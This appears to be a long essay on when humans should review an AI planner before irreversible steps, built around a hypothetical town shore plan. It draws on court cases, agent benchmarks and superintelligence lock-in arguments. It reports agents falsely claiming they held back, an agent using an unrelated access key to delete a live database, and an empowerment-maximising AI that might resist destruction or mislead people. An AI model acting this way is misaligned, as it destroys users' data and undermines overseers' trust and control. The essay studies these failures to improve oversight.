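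The vase on the belt and the vase in the house require opposite behavior from the agent. People want it to reverse the harm it causes but keep the good it was sent to do, and comparing two states of the world doesn't distinguish between these effects. Doing nothing also isn't always a sensible baseline. If a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, and an agent judged against that crash would not be penalized for spilling coffee on the seats.

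The same problems would arise on the shore. Suppose that storms will destroy the wetland in year eight if the town does nothing. A planner with a starting-state baseline has a reason to protect the wetland, and also to stop the fishing crews from selling their boats. With an inaction baseline, the quay's penalty falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in year eight, because the wetland would have gone by then anyway. That is reasonable if nobody could have saved the wetland. But if a cheap bank of stones would have protected it, this planner has no reason to suggest one. An approver should ask what the planner assumed would happen if the town did nothing, and who checked that assumption.

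### Later versions

These methods date from 2018 to 2020, and their designers tested them on agents that learned one small world from scratch. A language-model planner has no well-defined list of states to average over, and "doing nothing" is hard to define when the plan is for a town. Later researchers have kept the basic idea but replaced some parts of the methods.

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a robot planner that adds the expected cost of future tasks to the cost of the present one. In one example, the robot has to move a block into a red area, and another block is in the way. A planner that considers only the present task puts the obstacle in the blue area, which the robot needs for its next task. The anticipatory planner puts it elsewhere, at a small extra cost. This method needs no separate penalty for blocking later tasks, but someone has to supply the likely future tasks.

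*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) revises the two most awkward parts of attainable utility preservation. It lets designers use any scoring function in place of learned estimates of what the agent could achieve. It also adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent is working, using *conformal* methods, statistical techniques for keeping an error rate near a chosen level. The result is a guarantee about how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. That could suit an agent that edits thousands of files. It gives little assurance about a quay, because the town will build only one and the guarantee allows for some failures.

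### Planners that don't know what people want

A penalty protects many ends because the agent doesn't know which one people will choose. The agent could also try to find out. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an *assistance game*, in which an assistant and a user share a goal, but the assistant starts out unsure what it is. Because the assistant succeeds only by achieving what the user really wants, it has a reason to learn about the goal and no reason to trick the user into giving it good ratings.

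Rohin Shah and colleagues gave an example in 2020 of how such an assistant can put off a choice. A robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy, and it doesn't know which filling they want. It makes the dough, which every pie needs, and leaves the filling until the person can tell it. The robot waits because it expects to learn something that will change what it does, not because a rule requires it to keep its options open.

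On the shore, a survey of the creeks is a bit like the dough, since it would be useful for several of the ends. To see when such a planner would go further, suppose again that the town will come to favour the port, housing or the wetland, and that its favourite is worth 90 and each of the others 30. If waiting five years for residents to decide loses a tenth of the value, waiting is worth 81. If the planner thinks there is a chance p that they will favour the port, building it now is worth 30 + 60p, so the planner builds at once if p is above 85%.

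This protection depends on the planner being unsure what the town wants. If it misreads the brief and is 95% sure that the town wants a port, it has no reason to ask. The approver should know how sure the planner is and what evidence it is relying on. More communication doesn't always help, because when a person and an assistant each know things the other doesn't, an assistant that can communicate more may be less willing to defer.

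Assistance games are also hard to solve. Laidlaw and colleagues note that researchers had explored them only in simple settings, and their work tries to scale them up. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, presents the first learning algorithms with proven efficiency for a version in which the assistant and the person interact repeatedly. The assistant sees only what the person does, and the researchers measure how far the pair's total results fall short of the best they could have achieved with hindsight. An assistant that schedules ships could learn from its early mistakes in this way, but one that decides whether to build the port has only one attempt.

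A deeper objection is that there may be no settled goal to discover. If residents would grow to like whatever the town built, an assistant could spend years trying to learn a preference that its own first step will create.

### Whose options stay open?

Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that side-effect penalties measure what the agent could still achieve, not what people could. Suppose the town's planner gains control of the accounts, the contractors and the only working model of the tides. Its penalty is zero because it could still achieve any of the five ends, even though the residents could no longer achieve any of them without it.

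Heitzig and Potham would have the AI system increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve whatever they might want. They first set this out in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). With their preferred settings, a person's power, in bits, is

power = log₂ of the sum, over possible goals g, of C(g)²

C(g) is roughly the chance that the person would achieve goal g if they had that goal. Squaring the chances favours goals that people can rely on achieving. Two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0. If the residents act as one person and are sure to achieve any goal still open to them, the quay leaves them with 1 bit, the road with 2 and the lease with 2.3. If the wetland goal had only a 50% chance after the lease, the lease would leave them with 2.1.

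The system never has to infer which goal people have, so it avoids acting confidently on the wrong one. It does need a good model of how people behave and what they can do. That model can allow for human mistakes, so the system wouldn't give the council so many options that its members couldn't tell them apart.

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

total = −log₂ of the sum, over people, of 2^(−ξ × power)

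A higher ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. Suppose ξ is 1 and a fisherman and a port operator each have two certain options, or 1 bit, so the total is 0. If the quay leaves the fisherman with one option, the total falls below 0 however much the operator gains. But large enough gains for two other people could make up for the fisherman's loss. In general, the formula protects someone's last choice against gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others who also start with 1 bit. In a town of 10,000, protecting one resident against everyone else would take a ξ of about 13. At modest settings, a port that served most of the town could therefore still pass even if it left a few people with no choice.

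The evidence that such a system would behave well is still slight. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a gridworld where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and one door. The 2026 paper derives the objective from stated principles, such as a preference for equality, and works out its consequences in simple cases, but it reports no new experiments.

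A planner can ask for confirmation before an irreversible act. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and makes mistakes equally often when confirming. Asking once reduces the chance that the system carries out a wrong order from 10% to about 1.2%. Asking twice reduces it to about 0.1%, but if each delay does a little harm, the system does better to ask only once. The calculation treats mistakes as independent slips, like pressing the wrong button, but a council that has misunderstood the plan will probably misunderstand it again when the planner asks for confirmation.

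Other consequences are more troubling. A system with this objective would usually let people pause it, unless it expected them to do so too often or thought its help too valuable to lose. It would usually stop them from destroying it, because they would then lose its help for good. It might also mislead people about one another if that helped them coordinate, for example by telling each landowner on the shore that all the neighbours had already agreed to leave room for a marsh. It could gain more power than the people it serves if it made discoveries that only it could understand.

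Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, since the system would cause them only when they increased people's total power. That is hard to accept from an approver's position, because the town's ability to get rid of the system would depend on the system's own estimate of its usefulness, and the people trying to press the button would be those who doubted that estimate. Heitzig and Potham themselves call for thorough independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

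A town could use the measure without making it an agent's goal. Heitzig and Potham mention treating it as a limit, so that a planner pursues some other objective but may not let people's power fall below its starting level. They warn that no plan might meet this limit. In the shore example, by the simple count above, the limit would rule out both the quay and the road. The council could instead ask for the figure for each first step, both for the whole town and separately for the fishing crews and other groups, and require the planner to justify any large drop.

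## Placing human review before the step that settles the outcome

A planner's reasons for closing off ends are useful only if the council reads them while it can still refuse. The *point of commitment* is the moment after which a review can no longer change the outcome without unacceptable losses. It may come long before the largest payment or the formal vote, so an approver has to look for it.

### A ten-step plan for the shore

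Suppose the town's planner chooses the freight port, sets out ten steps and schedules the council's first review after step five:

| Step | Acceptable ends still open |
|---|---|
| 1. Survey the creeks | all five |
| 2. Dig out the mud and build the quay wall | port, fishing harbour |
| 3. Dredge the approach | port, fishing harbour |
| 4. Give a shipping line sole use of the quay for 30 years | port |
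| 5. Install cranes | port |
| *First review* | |
| 6–10. Lay a siding, build warehouses, open the port, add a berth, hand over to an operator | port |

By the time of the review, four of the five ends are no longer possible. The council can still discuss whether the port needs a second berth, but not whether the town wants a port.

The usual review schedules wouldn't reliably fix this. If the council reviews the plan every December, contractors can dig out the mud in a few weeks in spring, between reviews. A review at the end comes after the mud is gone, so it can only help with the next plan.

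A spending limit can trigger human review too late, even on an expensive project. Suppose the digging for a 100 million quay costs 2 million and the wall 98 million, and the council has to approve any payment above 10 million. An AI agent with access to the accounts could order the digging by itself. The council would then vote on the wall after the town had lost the wetland.

The earlier table of tastes gives a better measure of how much each action harms the town. If residents may come to favour the port, housing or the wetland, the open options are worth 90 before the digging, 70 after it and 50 once the wall has used up the budget. The digging and the wall each reduce that value by 20, although the wall costs 49 times as much.

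The council should therefore hold its main review before the step that most reduces the value of the remaining options. If a small action makes sense only as preparation for a larger one, the council should review both before the small one begins. On the shore, that means a full review before anyone digs. The creek survey can go ahead without one because it closes off no options.

A shorter review belongs before step four, when the shipping contract rules out the fishing harbour. The table of tastes shows no loss at that step only because it omits the harbour, which the fishing crews would want counted.

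### How spending changes the right answer

A review can also come too late when nothing physical stands in the way of turning back. Suppose the council has to either abandon the quay or finish it, and the finished quay is again worth 300 million with the shipping line and nothing without it. Sunk costs don't count, so the chance at which the council should give up depends on how much is left to pay:

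| Spent so far (millions) | Left to pay (millions) | Abandon the quay if the chance of the line coming is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 33% |
| 10 | 90 | 30% |
| 40 | 60 | 20% |
| 70 | 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 0 | never |

Even with better reviewers, the council should refuse if it learns at the start that the chance is only 25%, but finish the wall if it learns this after spending 40 million.

Signing a contract can have the same effect as spending. If the town would owe 40 million for cancelling, the third row describes its position on the day it signs, before it has paid anything.

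Before accepting a review date, an approver can ask whether the worst plausible news would still stop the project then. A review held after the town has spent more than 40 million is a formality if no forecaster is likely to put the chance below 20%.

### When did the US government commit itself to a whale hunt?

American courts have had to decide when a government agency has taken the step that settles the outcome. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them, but it doesn't require them to choose the least harmful option. The study can therefore affect the decision only if officials read it before they make up their minds.

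The best-known case on timing is *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Makah, a tribe in Washington state, have a right to hunt whales under an 1855 treaty but stopped in the 1920s, when commercial whaling had nearly wiped out the gray whale. After the government took the recovered whales off the endangered list in 1994, the tribe asked for help getting a quota from the International Whaling Commission.

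In March 1996, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed a contract with the tribe, promising to propose a quota to the commission and to help manage the hunt. NOAA didn't issue a draft environmental assessment until August 1997. It finished the assessment that October, four days after signing a second contract and one day before the commission met. The assessment found no significant impact.

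By two votes to one, the judges held that NOAA had reached the point of commitment when it signed the 1996 contract. If the assessment had then found serious harm, NOAA might have had to break its promise to the tribe, and the judges thought this had probably slanted the result. They told the government to suspend the agreement and start the assessment again. They added that an agency may prefer one option before its review begins. NOAA's mistake was to bind itself when it could have made its promise conditional on the assessment.

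Judge Kleinfeld dissented. The tribe couldn't hunt until the commission had approved a quota and NOAA had issued regulations, and the second contract didn't oblige NOAA to issue any. In Kleinfeld's view, nothing was irretrievable while the hunt still depended on a regulatory decision. The assessment ran to 200 single-spaced pages of expensive expert work, which would have been wasted if the commission had refused a quota. Kleinfeld also warned that if courts punish agencies for recording a preference, officials will just stop writing their preferences down.

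The judges disagreed about whether to consider an agency's legal power to refuse or how likely it was to use that power. Legal power is easier to verify, since a town can check its contracts in an afternoon. But the majority's focus on likelihood is better for an approver, who wants to know whether refusal is still realistic. A council probably won't vote against a port it has promised to a shipping line, a haulage firm and a school for crane drivers, even if it still has the power to do so.

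Other rulings show how a contract can leave room for a later refusal. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that the environmental study had to come before any oil and gas lease that let the company build roads and drill without further permission, but could come later if the government kept the power to forbid drilling. Environmental Law Reporter's *Village of False Pass v. Clark* describes a similar ruling that an offshore lease sale was not an irreversible commitment. The town could likewise sign a construction contract under which no digging starts until the council has held its review and voted again.

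The majority in *Metcalf* also relied on a 1985 case about a forest road. The US Forest Service wanted to build the road before studying the timber sales it would serve. The court required it to study the two together, because once the road existed, the case for selling the timber would be stronger. For the same reason, the shore's main review comes before the digging.

### A ban on committing during the review

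The Endangered Species Act deals with timing more directly. Under section 7, a federal agency whose project may harm a protected species must consult the government's wildlife services. Once formal consultation starts, section 7(d) forbids the agency and any permit applicant from making an irreversible commitment of resources that might rule out alternatives. A committee of senior officials can exempt a project from the act, but the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains that, under the ordinary procedure, the committee may do so only if nobody has broken this ban. A developer who commits resources early to pressure the government into approving a project therefore loses one way of getting permission.

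Congress created that committee in 1978, after the discovery of a small fish, the snail darter, had stopped work on the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee. In January 1979 the committee refused to exempt the dam. Its members concluded that the benefits wouldn't justify even the cost of finishing it, although almost all of the money had already been spent. Congress exempted the dam by a separate law later that year, and the reservoir filled. So when a project is nearly complete, reviewers may be overruled even if they have good reasons for stopping it.

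### Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026

The legal basis for *Metcalf*'s timing test has since weakened. The judges drew the test largely from government-wide regulations that required agencies to begin their studies "at the earliest possible time". The White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew those regulations in April 2025, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final in January.

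The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) then moved most of the department's procedures into a handbook, which it can change more quickly. The act still requires an environmental impact statement to list any irreversible commitments of resources. It is less clear how early the statement must come, and a court that wanted to follow *Metcalf* would now have less text to rely on.

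On 30 March this year, a federal court in California struck down several of the Endangered Species Act's consultation rules, according to Endangered Species Law and Policy's *Endangered Species Act Evolving?* (2026), and the government has proposed to bring most of them back. The next day, the act's exemption committee met for the first time in more than 30 years and exempted oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. It used a clause that requires an exemption whenever the Secretary of Defense finds one necessary for national security reasons. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act doesn't define those reasons or specify what the finding must contain. Several groups have challenged the decision in court.

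A larger change may be close. Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 December the House passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 249 votes to 176 and sent it to President Trump. The bill gives opponents 150 days to bring many kinds of legal challenge. According to Legal 500's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026), which described the bill in mid-November, courts that found a NEPA violation could generally no longer cancel an approval or halt the work, and would instead send the matter back to the agency to reconsider by a deadline. The version introduced in September would also limit when agencies may reopen approvals, according to National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026).

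Supporters say that reviews and lawsuits can delay projects by a decade or more, and the delays affect power lines and solar farms as well as pipelines. Those delays are a real problem, and a deadline for reviews needn't make them come too late. The limit on remedies is more worrying for an approver. If construction continues while an agency reconsiders, each month of work lowers the threshold for finishing, as in the quay table. A court could find the review unlawful, and the agency could then redo it properly and correctly conclude that it was too late to stop. Associated Press' *Senate Approves Bill to Speed Up Permitting Reviews* (2026) reports environmental groups' related objection that the bill would lock in fossil fuel development.

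### Two Dutch railways

In *Metcalf* there was a signed, dated contract, but often no such document exists. In 2010, Chantal Cantarelli, Bent Flyvbjerg and two co-authors studied two large Dutch rail projects: the Betuweroute, a freight line from Rotterdam to the German border, and HSL-South, a high-speed line from Amsterdam towards Belgium. They concluded that in both cases the real decision to build came well before the formal one.

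The projects showed several signs of lock-in. Officials had already spent time and money on them, felt a need to justify earlier choices, became more committed as problems appeared, and stopped considering alternatives. By the time of the formal decision, refusal was hardly practical.

This also affects how people measure cost overruns. Analysts usually compare a project's final cost with the estimate at the formal decision to build. Estimates at the time of the real decision were often much lower, so the politicians who made it relied on figures that fell short of the final cost by more than the official overrun.

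Two projects that ran far over budget can't show how common this is, and the real decision is easier to identify afterwards than at the time. But some signs are visible early. If the town's staff update their figures for the port every month and haven't touched those for the wetland since spring, the council may already have decided without a vote. The council could require current estimates for at least two ends until the main review is over.

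### Will an AI agent stop before an irreversible step?

An agent that recognised the point of commitment and asked for a decision there would solve much of the problem. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing tool or a contradiction in the instructions. The agent should complete one task and refuse or ask a question in the other. It passes only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

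The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same. On average, the models did the right thing in 81% of the tasks they should have completed and 59% of those they should have declined. Being good at completing tasks didn't make a model better at declining them.

Agents were no more careful when a task would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of cases where acting meant altering records or sending something, and in 61.8% of cases that called only for a report. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that agents treat irreversible steps differently.

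Agents also often acted before raising a problem. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Where the problem came to light during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen the evidence. In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back, which would mislead an approver who read only the agent's summary.

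These results need some discounting. An AI system generated the tasks, each model tried each task once, and stronger models have appeared since. A November study suggests that the newest ones are much more careful in some situations. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. Sometimes two reservations matched, and the researchers varied how much of this the search tool revealed. They compared 36 earlier models with three recent ones, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6:

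| What the search returned | Earlier models that acted at once | Newest models that acted at once |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, the only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two matches, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

When the newest models were given a count of matching reservations, they always looked up the second one and never cancelled the wrong one by guessing, but when nothing indicated a second reservation, they acted almost every time. Zhao and colleagues prove that this has nothing to do with ability. If everything an agent can read is the same whether one record matches or two, it can't act less often when there are two unless it asks first every time. Instructing the agent to be careful doesn't help it tell the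 cases apart.

The same problem arises at the shore if the land register returns only the first claim on a property. The planner might buy out a grazing tenant and order the digging without learning that the fishing crews have a right to land their boats there. A more capable planner would do the same. The approver should ask whether the searches that the first step relies on returned every result.

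Changing the tool can work better than changing the agent. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the lookup tool returned the wrong customer first, earlier models altered that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and the two newest models tested did so in about a fifth. The researchers also tested a version of the tool that required a street address before releasing any account. As long as the customer gave the right street, agents could not alter the wrong account. Agents using this version completed 66.5% of the tasks, about the same as when only one customer had that name and postcode.

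The study also found that the ability to undo an action can make agents less careful. When 13 earlier models learned that they could reverse a cancellation, those that had been holding back acted more often. Of the 12 that went ahead despite a count of two reservations, 11 mentioned the second reservation in half of those cases or fewer. The ability to reverse a cancellation is of little use if the user isn't told about the second reservation and so may not know there is anything to reverse.

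### When should an agent interrupt a long task?

If agents can't be relied on to choose when a human should review their work, designers can schedule the review. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when checks save the most time. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result looked wrong, the participants went back to the beginning, looked for the first bad step, corrected it and waited for the agent to redo everything after it. Infrequent checks make this search and the repeated work longer, but frequent checks take up time even when nothing is wrong.

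Their model uses the probability that the agent gets each step right and the time needed to check, find an error and redo a step. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time. A task can be unreliable even when each step is fairly reliable. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten in a row only about 35% of the time.

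Zhou and colleagues tried the schedule on 48 people, using simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game, with tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Checks along the way cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, compared with a single check at the end. Four-fifths of the participants preferred them. Nearly all of the benefit came from early mistakes:

| Where the agent made its mistake | Change in total time with checks along the way |
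|---|---|
| Early | about 29% less |
| Middle | about 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

This supports putting reviews near the start of a plan, but for a different reason than in the shore example. In the experiment, the agent could redo everything, so mistakes only lost it time. Early mistakes lost it more time because they left more to redo.

The model also places each check after the agent has taken the step. That works for adding an item to a shopping cart, but not for digging out a seed bank, which can't be undone. Setting a huge penalty for redoing a step wouldn't fix this, because a check just before the digging would cover only the steps already taken, not the digging itself. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. For irreversible steps, those checks would have to happen before the agent acts.

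### The cost of asking too often

Having a person approve everything is less safe than it might seem, because people who receive many requests get into the habit of saying yes. A 2006 review of prescribing software found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of its drug safety alerts. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission.

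A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers aren't paying attention. Many of the drug alerts were irrelevant, and most of a coding agent's requests are probably harmless. But the one harmful request looks like all the others. If the shore planner sends 200 requests and an officer spends a minute on each, the digging gets one minute of review. If it sends only the digging and the shipping contract, the officer can spend 100 minutes on each in the same total time.

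Irreversible actions may be rare enough for human review of each one to be practical. In February 2026 Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible, which would mean eight review requests for every thousand actions. The company used an AI system to classify the actions one at a time, so the estimate could miss steps that are irreversible only in combination.

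Review has costs, as Judge Kleinfeld pointed out. Suppose a thorough review of the quay costs 1.5 million in staff time and delay. Stopping a quay that no ship would use saves 100 million if work hasn't started, so the review pays for itself if it has more than a 1.5% chance of doing that. After the town has spent 70 million, stopping the quay saves only 30 million, and the chance has to be above 5%. A review can also wrongly refuse a quay that the shipping line would have used. That mistake loses the town 200 million, so even a 1% chance of it costs more than the review.

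On these numbers, one careful review before the digging is easy to justify, but a second review halfway through construction is much harder to justify. A council that adds reviews to reassure itself may end up with several that can't change anything, and with tired reviewers for the one before the digging.

Who writes the assessment also matters. The majority in *Metcalf* doubted that officials who had promised a whale hunt could judge it fairly. An AI planner that has just recommended the quay is in a similar position if the council asks it to assess the quay's effects. A separate system, or a person who hasn't seen the recommendation, could at least draw up the list of what the digging would close off.

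### What the AI companies' rules say

Leading AI companies publish guidelines for how their models should behave, some of which address irreversible actions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls for special caution with potentially destructive actions. It says that pausing for human confirmation is generally most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. Because waiting for people can slow long tasks considerably, it also suggests that Claude find ways to keep working in the meantime, for example by making its choices clear and reversible.

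OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells models to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy, prefer approaches that are easy to reverse, and make side effects clear, especially those that may be irreversible, before acting. When OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had trained the agent to ask before taking actions with real consequences, such as purchases.

These rules correctly put the pause before the action. But they describe what the companies aim for in training, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that models from both companies often fell short. The rules also depend on the model noticing that an action is irreversible. Deleting a database is an obvious case, but a model could easily treat signing a 30-year contract for the sole use of a quay as ordinary paperwork, because it destroys nothing.

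An incident in April 2026 showed why a rule inside the model isn't enough. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with a Claude model. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent had a problem with its login details during a routine task. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database and recent backups. The deletion took nine seconds. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data and changed the command the agent had used, so that deletions now take effect after a delay.

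The agent needed nobody's approval because the key allowed it to delete anything. Narrower permissions would have stopped it regardless of what it believed about the task. The delay that Railway added works differently, by making a deletion final only some time after the command, when a person may have noticed. A town could do both by giving its planner an account that can't pay contractors and having the bank hold any large payment for two weeks.

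### From tasks of minutes to plans of decades

In all the agent experiments, the researchers knew the correct answer in advance. Even so, the people Zhou and colleagues first observed missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In two of these, the agent had booked a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport, which wasn't obviously a mistake. Most questions about the shore are more like the hotel booking than like a wrong item in a shopping cart, and reviewers can't catch an error if nobody can yet say what the right choice would have been.

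A four-minute task is also too short for anything to come to depend on a mistake, so the point of commitment stays where the researchers put it. On the shore, that point can move earlier without the council noticing, as a haulage firm buys the next field or the last fishing crew sells its boat. A review date that was early enough when the council approved the plan may then come too late.

The people also change over 20 years. Zhou and colleagues' participants worked for about 15 minutes and remembered what they had asked for, but a council reviewing step four may include nobody who voted on step one. Its members may take the port for granted because they have never seen the list of alternatives. They are perhaps less likely to consent out of habit than someone who clicks through a hundred requests a day, but no short experiment can measure either effect over decades.

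The court cases and the Dutch railways cover years and involve real commitments, but they are few, and people studied them because something had gone wrong. None involved a plan written by an AI system.

A town can collect some of the missing evidence itself. Before step one, it can write down the date it expects each end to close, then check every few months whether any have closed early. If the wetland was supposed to remain possible until the digging in year two, but the tenant's drains have already dried out the mud, the council should hold its review earlier.

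## Judging the first large decisions after superintelligence

The town's plan covers one shore for 20 years, but some philosophers and economists apply similar reasoning to much larger decisions that people may face soon after they build *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at everything. Three such decisions are who may claim resources in space, whether AI systems should enforce a constitution or treaty indefinitely, and how fast industry should expand. Nobody has yet made decisions on this scale, so the evidence is mostly arguments and simple models, and is much weaker than the evidence about power plants or railways.

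### Why early choices might last

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that, within the lifetimes of people alive today, the effects of choices may stop fading as empires fall and customs change. He is responding to a common objection to planning for the distant future, which is that the effects of today's choices will fade in this way. MacAskill looks for what he calls *persistent path dependence*, meaning effects that could easily have gone another way, last for much of civilisation's existence, and change how good we should expect the future to be.

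MacAskill takes a definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work people can do.) Under this definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards.

This definition is broader than the earlier one, in which changing course had become very difficult or unlikely. For example, if one country becomes dominant instead of another, that counts as lock-in if it narrows where later changes in the country's government can lead, even if its government goes on changing for centuries. The definition has no sharp boundary, since it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable".

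MacAskill expects two changes to make lock-in easier. People who want to control the future will have better means to do so, such as much longer lives and the ability to choose the values of the AI systems that succeed them. And fewer things will upset their plans, because there may be no rival powers and few important inventions left to make.

Power that is secure for a short time can become secure for a long time. MacAskill imagines a world government that will very probably last ten years. It uses those years to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure the next 40, and so on. For this to continue forever, each period has to be safer than the one before. A government with a 10% chance of falling in every period has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance of falling starts at 10% and halves each period,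 the government has an 81% chance of never falling. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity* and thinks it is probably already achievable. If so, the world could be committed to an outcome before anyone has the technology to make it permanent.

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That figure is his personal judgment and doesn't come from a model. He also cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gives a 77% chance of AGI by 2045, but AGI could arrive without people using it to lock anything in.

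### Who may claim resources in space

The sun gives off about a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth. A country or company that captured much of it first could outgrow all others without fighting a war. Claims to other stars could last even longer, because if a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, its first owners can keep it for as long as they like. A finders-keepers rule would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Either could close off a more equal division, or a future in which people leave most of space untouched.

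The irreversible step may be launching the first probe that can build a colony and send out more probes. Nobody could catch it if it travelled close to the speed of light. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's output would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to every other galaxy. Claims inside the solar system look easier to reverse, since a government could take back an asteroid from the company that owns it, but only while the government is stronger than the company.

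In the essay on improving the future that Forethought published alongside the one on path dependence, MacAskill suggests several ways to delay such claims. Governments could ban some uses of space resources or require approval from many countries. The rules could take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. New space laws could also require international agreement before travel beyond the solar system, which MacAskill thinks few people would oppose today. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes pushing for a reading of the Outer Space Treaty under which seizing resources is clearly illegal. The philosopher Caleb, whose book *The Case Against The Stars* came out in 2026, would go further and hold back any effectively irreversible settlement until people have demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering.

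The 1% trigger may come too late. A space economy that doubled every year would go from 1% of the Earth's present economy to 100% in under seven years. Countries might not finish negotiating the rules in that time, so they would need to agree on them before the trigger is reached.

If everyone waited a few decades, they would lose only a tiny part of what the stars offer, because most stars will shine for billions of years. But if one country waits alone, others may take everything first. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that serious delays can require more international agreement than is feasible, and calls it especially promising to decide early how to allocate property and resolve disputes.

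But deciding early can also close off ends. In *AI 2040*, a plan the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In its epilogue, people receive shares of the reachable universe. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that this would make permanent whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when AGI arrived. If resources buy years of life, people with small shares would die about 1,000 times sooner than the richest.

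### A constitution that AI systems enforce

MacAskill describes how a dominant government could make a constitution last indefinitely. The government would train an AGI to enforce the constitution, and either give it control of the police and army or make their robots obey it. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident could destroy them all. As the working copies learned and changed, the government would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do.

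This would close off every form of society that the constitution forbids, including improvements that its authors never imagined. People can get around an ordinary constitution through revolution, neglect or a new generation of judges, but an AI enforcer would exist to prevent that. Any way back would therefore have to be part of the enforcer's instructions from the start, and people would have to be able to use it without the enforcer's consent.

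Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a scheme in which every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI more powerful than anything in the colony the probe founds. This "nightwatchman" would stop colonists from seizing others' resources, creating suffering on an astronomical scale or triggering a disaster that could destroy the universe, if physics allows one. Enforcement would have to be local because news of a crime could take millions of years to reach another galaxy.

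The proposal acknowledges that this would itself be a lock-in event, and suggests two ways to make it less permanent. Legitimate authorities could send updated rules, and the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. If the rules are easy to update, an aggressor may rewrite them, but if they are hard to update, a mistake may never be corrected. Identical nightwatchmen could all share one fault, while using a variety of designs makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. Its proposers would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

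Refusing all such enforcement would also have a downside, because without it rivals may be unable to trust any agreement that would prevent a war. An expiry date would suit a treaty between neighbours better than a rule for distant galaxies, where nobody could meet to renew it. For the galaxies, it makes more sense to settle the rules before any probe leaves, so that people can take their time over them.

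### How fast industry expands

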